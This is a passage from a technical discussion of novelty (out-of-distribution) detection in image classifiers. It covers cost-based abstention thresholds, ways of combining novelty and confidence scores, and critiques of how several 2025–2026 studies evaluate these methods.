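The false-alarm rate should also depend on the cost of a miss. If a miss costs C and novel inputs make up a share s of the total, the cheapest rule flags an input when

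p_novel(x) / p_familiar(x) > (1 − s) / (s(C − 1))

With s = 5%, the ratio must exceed 19 when C = 2, but only 1 when C = 20. If the scores of familiar and novel inputs follow Gaussians with equal spreads, a detector that catches 60% of novel inputs at a 5% false-alarm rate has an AUROC of 91%.

| Cost of a miss | Cheapest false-alarm rate | Novel inputs missed | Total cost | Total cost at a 5% rate |
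|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% | 36 | 92 | 118 |
| 6 | 5% | 20 | 198 | 198 |
| 20 | 17% | 9 | 375 | 478 |
| 100 | 47% | 2 | 666 | 2,078 |

If the penalty for missing a novel input is 2, the detector with a 5% false-alarm rate does worse than no detector, which would have a total penalty of 100. If the penalty is 100, it does worse than checking all 1,000 inputs. In these cases, a good threshold matters more than the few points of AUROC that separate most Bayesian and plug-in methods. Choosing that threshold requires an estimate of how common novel inputs will be, which the training data rarely provide.

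### Combining novelty and confidence

A novelty detector misses most of a classifier's errors on familiar inputs. The network trained in *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) mislabels about 7% of CIFAR-10 test images. If the familiar inputs in the example had the same error rate, and the detector flagged right and wrong answers equally often, it would let through about 64 wrong labels on familiar inputs, in addition to the 20 novel inputs.

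Chow's rule extends naturally to both kinds of mistake. The expected cost of answering is

P(novel | x) · (cost of a miss) + P(familiar | x) · P(wrong label | x, familiar) · (cost of a wrong label)

and the classifier should abstain when this exceeds the cost of abstaining. Suppose abstaining costs 1, a wrong label costs 5 and a missed novel input costs 20. An input with a 4% chance of being novel and a confidence of 88% has an expected cost of 0.8 + 0.58, or 1.38, so the classifier should abstain. Two separate thresholds, each set where its own risk alone would justify abstaining, would accept this input, because neither risk reaches 1 by itself.

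*Know When to Abstain* (2025) instead uses a single score for both kinds of mistake, the ratio of the density of inputs the classifier gets right to the density of those it gets wrong. This is simpler, but the basic ratio doesn't penalize mistakes on novel inputs more heavily.

Most methods that combine scores are less formal than either of these. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds, one on a novelty score and one on confidence, and accepts an input only if it passes both. It evaluates this rule by F1, which combines the share of accepted inputs that are correctly labelled with the share of familiar inputs that are accepted and correctly labelled. On the OpenOOD benchmark, adding the novelty score gave notable gains for far novelty but only marginal ones for near novelty.

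Part of this advantage comes from how it is measured. Li, Sha and colleagues search all pairs of thresholds on the test data, including pairs in which one threshold accepts everything, and report the best F1. Two scores can therefore never do worse than one. F1 also weights errors in a fixed way. In the example with 1,000 inputs, adding the novelty detector lowers F1 from 90.5% to 89.6%, because it rejects more correct answers than novel inputs. The detector would still be worth using if missing a novel input were much worse than rejecting a correct answer.

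Another approach, used in *CORE* (2026), is to put a confidence score and a feature score on the same scale and add them, so that an extreme value of either can flag an input. The feature score uses a part of the features that the confidence score mostly doesn't use, and the two scores had a correlation of only 0.30 to 0.40. However, a very ordinary value on one score can cancel an unusual value on the other.

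Li, Lu and colleagues tried a similar sum of the Mahalanobis score and the highest class probability. The sum improved detection of texture photographs for some networks but had no clear advantage on two other collections of novel images. Both scores come from the same features, so when a novel image has the features of a familiar one, neither can detect it.

Adding a novelty score can also make a classifier worse at avoiding ordinary errors. Gogulapati compared confidence scores with a simple distance from the average features of the predicted class, and combined them using logistic regression. The table shows how well each score separated wrong labels from right ones on familiar images. The last column shows the share of images each score could accept under a rule designed to keep the error rate below 5%, with the threshold chosen using 1,000 labelled images.

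| Score | AUROC for errors | Images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 92.3% | 84.8% |
| Entropy, highest probability and distance | 88.1% | 80.6% |

Distance alone had an AUROC of 82.2%. With only 250 labelled images to set the threshold, neither distance alone nor the three-part score could guarantee an error rate below 5%, so the classifier would have had to abstain on everything. Gogulapati trained only one network, and the logistic regression's training data contained only 76 errors. The test also included no novel images, so it didn't measure how well the distance score detects them, which is the task it suits best.
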